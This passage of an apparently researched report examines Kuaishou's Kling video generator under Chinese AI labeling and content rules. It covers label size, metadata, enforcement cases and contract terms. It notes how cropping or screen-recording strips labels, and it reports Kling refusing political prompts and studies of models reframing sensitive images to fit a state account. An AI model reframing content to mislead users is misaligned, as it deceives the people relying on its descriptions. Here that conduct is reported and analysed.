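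It is also unclear whether either version of Kling writes the required metadata. Anyone with a downloaded clip can check by opening it in a metadata viewer and searching for "AIGC". In a file from the mainland version, the Label field should contain 1, and ContentProducer should identify Kling's operator by name or code. A change in ContentProducer could be an early public sign that Beijing Kling has taken over the service.

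### The Kuaishou app and its rivals

Several of Kuaishou's rivals explained their labeling plans around 1 September 2025. Douyin and Xiaohongshu issued guidance in August, according to Caixin's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025). Douyin told creators to declare their use of AI and planned to detect and label suspected AI material that was undeclared. Xiaohongshu published a three-step guide to tagging posts and reserved the right to add the tag itself. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Douyin would use metadata to check the source of undeclared content, and that WeChat prohibited users from deleting, forging or hiding labels added by its own tools.

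Neither report mentions Kuaishou. It is unclear whether the company published a similar notice at the time, what its detector looks for, or when its app first offered a declaration option. An outsider can check the declaration option by starting to post a video in the app. The detector is much harder to assess because a video without a notice could be real or an AI-generated one that the detector missed.

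Kuaishou helped write T/CFEII 0024-2025, an industry standard on how companies should manage AI labels. 中国电子信息行业联合会 (2025), an electronics and information industry federation, lists Beijing Kuaishou Technology among the drafters, along with Huawei's cloud business, iFlytek and Didi. The standard covers both generators and platforms. Kuaishou therefore very likely understood its duties, but its participation is not evidence that its products fulfill them.

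### One clip from Kling to Kuaishou

Suppose a user in China generates a ten-second vertical clip measuring 1080 by 1920 pixels. The label's text must be at least 5% as tall as the shortest side is long, which is 0.05 × 1080 = 54 pixels. The label must appear when the video opens and stay on screen for two seconds.

The standard's example shows the eight characters 人工智能生成合成 in the bottom right corner. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are tall, so at the minimum size this label would be about 432 pixels wide, or 40% of the picture's width. "AI生成" would also comply and would be only about 160 pixels wide. For a 4K clip of 2160 by 3840 pixels, the minimum height doubles to 108 pixels.

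When the user downloads the clip, the file should contain both the text and the metadata. When the user posts it on Kuaishou, the app should read the 1 in the Label field, show viewers a notice that the clip is AI-generated, and add its own name or code and number to the metadata. The user still has to declare that the clip is AI-generated, but the app should show the notice even if they don't.

Ordinary editing can easily remove the visible label. Cropping the video to a 1080 by 1080 pixel square in the middle removes 420 pixels from the top and 420 from the bottom, along with a label in the bottom corner. If Kling shows the label only for the minimum time, cutting the first two seconds also removes it and leaves eight seconds of video with the full picture.

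Resizing is less of a problem. If the user shrinks the whole clip to 720 by 1280 pixels, the text shrinks to 36 pixels, which is exactly the new minimum. But if the user places the upright clip inside a landscape video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, the clip has to shrink to 1080 pixels in height, which reduces the text to 54 × 1080 ÷ 1920, or about 30 pixels. The minimum for the new video is still 54.

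If later edits make the label too small, Kling's operator is not obviously at fault, provided the label was large enough when it supplied the file. Viewers then rely on the metadata, the uploader and the app for protection.

| File that reaches the app | Does the uploader declare it? | Notice that the rules require | Label value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata intact, with or without visible text | Yes or no | Is AI-generated | 1 |
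| Metadata gone | Yes | May be AI-generated | 2 |
| Metadata gone, visible text remains | No | Suspected, if the app detects the text | 3 |
| Metadata and visible text gone | No | Suspected, if the app detects other traces; otherwise none | 3 or no label |

Removing both labels takes little skill. A user can cut the opening, screen-record the rest and post it without declaring it. This would breach the duty to declare, and Article 10 of the Labeling Measures forbids malicious removal of labels. But viewers would see a notice only if the app's detector recognized the clip as AI-generated.

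Kuaishou may be better placed than its rivals to recognize clips from Kling. The privacy policy attached to the mainland API agreement provides for syncing accounts and content between Kling and Kuaishou. The company could store a digital fingerprint of each Kling clip and check uploads for matches, even when their metadata is gone. There is no public evidence that it does this, and the method would not identify clips from other companies' generators.

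### Micro-dramas

A rule from September 2026 reportedly requires a notice in every episode of an AI-made micro-drama, a series of very short episodes made for phones. Its exact text and any response from Kuaishou remain unconfirmed. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (October 2026) links tougher enforcement to labeling requirements and new sector-specific rules, but its summary does not name Kuaishou.

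Such a rule would cover episodes that lose their labels in editing. A producer may assemble an episode from dozens of Kling clips and cut the opening seconds from each, leaving the finished episode without a label even if every clip had a proper one when it left Kling. A notice in every episode would also reach people who start watching mid-series and would miss a notice shown only at the beginning.

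### How to test the labels

No known published test with a stated sample and method covers labels on Kling videos or notices on the Kuaishou app. The Caixin and SiliconANGLE reports describe what other platforms announced, but not how often those platforms' systems worked.

Testing Kling's own labels would be simple. A tester could generate clips in several formats with free and paid accounts, measure the label text's size and how long it stays on screen, and read the metadata. If 60 randomly chosen clips all had correct labels, the tester could be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of Kling's clips lacked correct labels. The mainland and international services would need separate samples.

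The app is harder to test lawfully. To find out whether it detects clips without metadata, a tester would have to post AI-generated videos without declaring them, which breaches the uploader's duty. Stripping the labels first could also violate Article 18 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which makes no exception for research. The Labeling Measures ban only "malicious" removal, so an honest tester has a better defense under them.

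A safer method is to collect videos that other people have already posted. With a random sample of 400 AI-generated videos, a tester could estimate the share with a notice to within about five percentage points. But it is hard to know which videos are AI-generated. Searching for captions that mention Kling would mostly find creators who are open about using it, whose videos are the most likely to have a notice already, so the result would probably make the app's labeling look better than it is.

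## Content controls, customers' duties and enforcement

While a generative AI service is running in China, its provider must block prohibited content, verify users' identities, keep logs, handle complaints and report violations. Kuaishou covers each of these duties in the agreement and privacy policy for Kling's mainland API customers. The documents describe what the company promises or reserves the right to do, but not how well its systems work.

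### Kling's terms and the continuing duties

| Duty | Rule | What Kuaishou's documents provide |
|---|---|---|
| Block prohibited content | Interim Measures, Articles 4 and 14; Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 10 | A ban on political, violent and pornographic input; automatic filtering |
| Verify identity | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 9 | A phone number for generating or publishing; possibly an ID card and face check for API buyers |
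| Keep logs | Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 10 | Records of the account, time and type of action, network addresses, hardware features and the user's input |
| Report violations | Interim Measures, Article 14; Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 10 | Kuaishou may give those records to the authorities without the user's consent |
| Handle complaints | Interim Measures, Article 15; Deep Synthesis Provisions, Article 12 | Contact by website, app, mini program, e-mail or post; a reply usually within 15 working days |

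Article 4 of the Interim Measures prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, promotes separatism or damages the "national image", as well as terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and harmful falsehoods. Kuaishou's own ban is broader, since Kling's privacy policy prohibits input containing anything related to politics. A prompt for a parliamentary debate would therefore break Kuaishou's rule even if it included nothing that Article 4 prohibits.

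Under Article 10 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, a provider may review inputs and outputs by machine or by hand. Kuaishou says that algorithms filter Kling's content, but warns that some output may still be flawed or upsetting and that the service cannot truly understand what users upload. Article 10 sets no minimum accuracy, so Kuaishou's warning is not an admission of a breach.

Kuaishou also claims in the API agreement that it only distributes, transmits and caches customers' data, without processing it. This clause is harder to defend because Kling, unlike a hosting service, generates new videos from text or pictures, and Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes a provider responsible as a producer of online content.

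Anyone can browse Kling without an account, but Kuaishou may refuse to let people generate or publish content if they withhold a phone number. A phone number is one of the forms of identification allowed under Article 9 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

The clause on giving data to the authorities applies when Kuaishou finds "illegal or undesirable" information, not only when it finds illegal information. Kuaishou cites a general regulation on online content as its legal basis, rather than the AI rules. Because the records include what the user typed, even a prompt that Kling refused could reach the authorities. Article 11 of the Interim Measures forbids providers from unlawfully keeping or sharing inputs that identify a user, but it offers little protection against a report that the law requires. Kuaishou gives no fixed period for keeping the logs, and it is unclear how often it hands them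 over.

### Political prompts that Kling refused

TechCrunch tested Kling on 24 July 2024, the day Kuaishou opened it to anyone with an e-mail address. Three prompts produced only an error message: "Democracy in China", "Tiananmen Square protests" and one asking for President Xi Jinping walking down the street. Most later reports drew on TechCrunch's article, which Creative Collaboration reposted as *A new Chinese video-generating model appears to be censoring politically sensitive topics* (2024). Digital Trends repeats the result, as does Digital Watch's *China’s new video-generating AI faces limitations due to political censorship*.

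The block seemed to depend on the prompt's wording. According to Digital Watch, Kling would still make videos related to these topics if the prompt did not name them. This suggests that Kling filtered prompts by keyword and checked the finished videos weakly or not at all, although Article 10 requires checks on both.

Three prompts are too few to show everything a filter blocks. An error message without a reason could also come from a technical fault, though three faults on three sensitive subjects would be unlikely. The version open to e-mail users served people outside China, to whom the Interim Measures probably do not apply. Kuaishou may therefore have used one filter for everyone, whether or not the rules required it abroad.

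The only newer test of Kling provides even weaker evidence. PiAPI's *Kling AI Censorship Explained (2025)* (2025) reports that Kling refused a satirical prompt about Donald Trump, while two other video generators, Luma Dream Machine and Wan, carried it out. PiAPI sells access to several video models and used the result to advertise its service. The scene put a real person under bedsheets, so Kuaishou's filter may have blocked it for the sexual suggestion or the use of someone's likeness rather than the politics. Wan's developer, Alibaba, is subject to the same Chinese rules, but Wan's weights are open, so PiAPI could have run it without Alibaba's filters.

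Neither test covers the newer Kling 3.0 series. Research on other kinds of Chinese models is more recent and much more careful. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) tested language models with requests that varied by type of political activity and by country. Chinese-developed models refused 42% of anti-government requests that only expressed an opinion and did not ask for help organizing anyone. For requests with a high potential for collective action, the refusal rate was a further 27.1 percentage points higher in English and 29.2 points higher in Chinese.

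Counting refusals can also miss some content controls. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports 21,708 trials of nine models that describe images. Newer generations refused less often but more often described sensitive pictures in line with the government's account, mainly when questioned in Chinese. A video generator could similarly respond to a request for the Tiananmen protests with a clip of tourists in a sunny square. A test that counts only error messages would record that request as fulfilled.

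A better test of Kling would use matched prompts, such as a protest in Beijing and a protest in Paris, in both languages and on both the mainland and international services. Repeating each prompt would separate filtering from random faults, though someone would still have to watch the clips. If the Beijing prompt failed in all five attempts and the Paris prompt in none of five, the probability that all five failures fell on the Beijing prompt by chance would be 1 in 252.

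### Political censorship and the regulator's aims

Critics argue that the rules make AI companies carry out political censorship. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots praised the Communist Party's "whole-process people's democracy" as superior to Western systems, in almost identical words each time. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) quotes Alex Colville's warning that foreign users of DeepSeek's model could spread China's system of social control abroad. The same worry applies to Kling, which earns most of its revenue overseas.

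The regulator's stated aims, in Article 1 of the Interim Measures, are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organizations. Many of the content rules serve aims that other countries share, such as preventing fraud, discrimination and the misuse of people's faces.

Article 4 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions requires services to keep to the "correct political direction", and the Interim Measures require them to uphold "core socialist values". The critics are therefore right that the rules require some political control. But the rules may not require Kling to block everything it does. No article prohibits a video about democracy in China, and under the national safety standard in force since November 2025, models should answer requests that are not obviously extreme or illegal.

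Vague wording gives a company good reason to block more than the rules require. A provider cannot know in advance what an official will consider harmful to the national image, and a refused prompt is much less likely to bring a penalty than an offensive video. Both content penalties that the internet regulator imposed on Kuaishou in 2025 and 2026 were for letting too much through.

### What Kuaishou asks of API customers

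In clause 3.10 of the API agreement, Kuaishou reminds customers that Kling involves generative AI and deep synthesis, and that they must meet their own duties on security assessment, algorithm filing, handling illegal content and labeling output. Kuaishou must give this reminder under Article 8 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which requires providers to prominently remind technical supporters and users of their security duties.

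Clause 3.2 allows customers to use the service only in mainland China unless the two sides agree otherwise. A customer that wants to sell a Kling-based app in Brazil would need Kuaishou's agreement. The limit also makes it harder for a customer to argue that its app serves a foreign public and so falls outside the Interim Measures. But Kuaishou does not specify whether the customer's software, staff or audience must be in the mainland.

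Customers must also keep records, supply them to state bodies on lawful request and help Kuaishou when officials inspect it. Kuaishou may check whether a customer has the necessary approvals and filings, but does not promise to. If it believes a customer's app breaks the law, it can demand changes, suspend the service or end the contract and keep the prepaid fees.

The financial terms heavily favor Kuaishou. A customer whose violation leads to a fine for Kuaishou must repay the loss, including reasonable legal fees, and the customer's liability has no stated limit. Kuaishou's liability to the customer is limited to what the customer pays in six months.

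Such terms can settle who does the filing, who pays and who may end the relationship, but they don't bind the CAC, which is not a party to the contract. Article 21 of the Interim Measures directs the penalties at the provider. If Kuaishou counts as the provider for a particular customer's app, the CAC can penalize Kuaishou whatever the contract says, though Kuaishou can try to recover a fine from the customer afterwards.

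### StreamLake's denial in the Wanqing agreement

StreamLake goes further in its agreement for Wanqing, which took effect on 15 August 2025. In part 3, clause 3, it denies being either a provider or a technical supporter. This denial is hard to reconcile with Article 23 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which defines a technical supporter by what a company does and makes no exception for platforms.

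Part 5 of the Wanqing agreement makes the denial look odder. It describes a customer that builds an app or offers a service on Wanqing as "a technical supporter or service provider". Under the agreement, then, a small firm that resells access to a model on Wanqing could be a technical supporter, while StreamLake, which runs the model for that firm, is not.

StreamLake also reserves powers that resemble a provider's duties. It may review the data and content that customers transmit, examine inputs to prevent harmful output, keep logs and other records, stop the service, report to the authorities and delete material without notice. These powers show that StreamLake does more than passively rent out computers, but they do not prove that it is a provider, since other Chinese laws also require online services to control illegal content.

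The denial is most plausible when customers bring their own models, because StreamLake then supplies mainly computing power and a court or regulator might see it as an ordinary cloud host. The denial is least plausible for the open-source models that StreamLake runs itself. Under part 3, clause 2, customers who choose these models take full responsibility for the safety of the output and for any filing their use requires. As with Kling, that promise could help StreamLake recover its losses, but a technical supporter still has its own duty to file under Article 19 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions.

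### Campaigns against AI misuse and missing labels

The CAC was visibly enforcing the labeling rules within three months of their start in September 2025. MLex's *China moves against mobile apps over lapses in AI-content labeling rules* (2025) reported on 26 November that officials had summoned the operators of "a batch of" apps, set deadlines for corrections and removed apps from stores or shut them down. Bird & Bird's *China TMT* reported that officials were also pursuing people who used AI to impersonate public figures in sales livestreams.

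On 12 February 2026, the CAC announced the results of several investigations into platforms that carried unlabeled AI content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. ChinaTalk's *Seedance, Kling and the Chinese AI Video Ecosystem* puts the crackdown at about 13,000 accounts and 540,000 pieces of content.

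The action closest to Kling's business came on 28 April. *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the CAC had summoned the operators of the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and the AI creation platform Dreamina. All three belong to ByteDance, Kuaishou's largest rival in short video. The CAC cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Interim Measures and the Labeling Measures, according to TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026), so this was a penalty under the AI rules. It shows that the CAC is willing to name a major company's generator.

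Platform users have also faced action. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that more than 98,000 social media accounts had been removed by early May. It is unclear how many were on Kuaishou. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that in March a Beijing court ordered a user to apologize and pay compensation for unlabeled AI videos that defamed a dead livestreaming host. It also reports that a recent CAC crackdown removed over 14,000 AI products and more than 6 million pieces of illegal information.

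ChinaTalk questions whether labeling protects viewers or mainly helps platforms avoid responsibility, and notes that the government is promoting AI video as a source of growth while tightening control. That promotion has not protected ByteDance from enforcement, so it does little to explain why there has been no similar case against Kling.

### Penalties involving Kuaishou

Chinese authorities penalized Kuaishou companies at least three times between September 2025 and February 2026. None of the published reasons concerns AI-generated content.

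| Date | Authority and company | Reason | Legal basis | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 September 2025 (announced) | Beijing internet regulator; Kuaishou | Celebrity gossip and trivia on the trending list | Provisions on online content governance | Summons, warning and order to correct; no amount reported |
| 30 January 2026 | National market regulator; Chengdu Kuaigou Technology | Inflated sales data, illegal wildlife trade and other e-commerce violations | Not established; imposed by the market regulator | 26.7 million yuan |
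| 6 February 2026 | Beijing internet regulator; Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Security failures and slow removal of illegal livestreams | Cybersecurity Law and Administrative Penalty Law | 119.1 million yuan, warning and order to correct |

News reports differ on the September action. Despite its headline, Reuters' *China fines Kuaishou, Weibo over content violations* (2025) describes only warnings, summonses and orders to correct. Luo and Li's *Platforms punished for lack of oversight* (2025) lists similar measures and adds that the regulator held the responsible people to account. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration Department lawfully investigates and handles the case* (2025) gives the legal basis, which is the same general regulation that Kuaishou cites when it reserves the right to pass on Kling users' data. Kuaishou accepted the decision and set up a team to make corrections,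 according to Capital FM (2025).

Caixin's *China Fines Kuaishou Unit $3.8 Million for E-Commerce Violations* (2026) reports that the January fine was against an e-commerce subsidiary and followed an investigation that began on 19 September 2025. The fine has no apparent connection with Kling or KwaiYii.

The February fine followed an attack on the Kuaishou app at around 10 p.m. on 22 December 2025, when pornographic and violent videos flooded its livestreams, a disruption described in Caixin's *Kuaishou Hit With $17 Million Fine After Livestreaming Breakdown* (2026). The regulator found that Kuaishou had not promptly fixed security weaknesses or immediately stopped the illegal content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China issued CNY 119.1 million fine against Kuaishou Technology*. MLex's *Chinese app Kuaishou fined 119.1 million yuan for cybersecurity,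 content lapses* (2026) names the two laws behind the penalty.

Kuaishou admitted that it had reacted too slowly, according to The Standard's *China fines Kuaishou over 17 million for failure to curb offensive content*. In its apology, quoted in *Video platform hit with fine by Beijing cyberspace authorities* (Cao, 2026), the company also acknowledged weaknesses in its emergency alerts and internal management. The case is relevant to AI because Kuaishou would need similar skills to find and remove illegal AI videos, but it is not evidence that Kling's filters or labels failed.

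Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, officials look first to the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes for penalties. If those contain none, officials can warn or publicly criticize a provider, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A fine for violating the AI rules could therefore cite the Cybersecurity Law, so the law cited does not always distinguish AI violations from other cases. The findings against Kuaishou in February concerned livestreams and system security, so the fine belongs under general cybersecurity and content law.

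No enforcement action reported up to July 2026 names Kuaishou or Kling for breaking the AI rules. Whether one followed later in the year is unconfirmed. The lack of a known penalty does not prove compliance, because the CAC did not name every app in its November 2025 campaign, it may never have inspected Kling closely, and officials can ask a company to correct a problem without announcing it.
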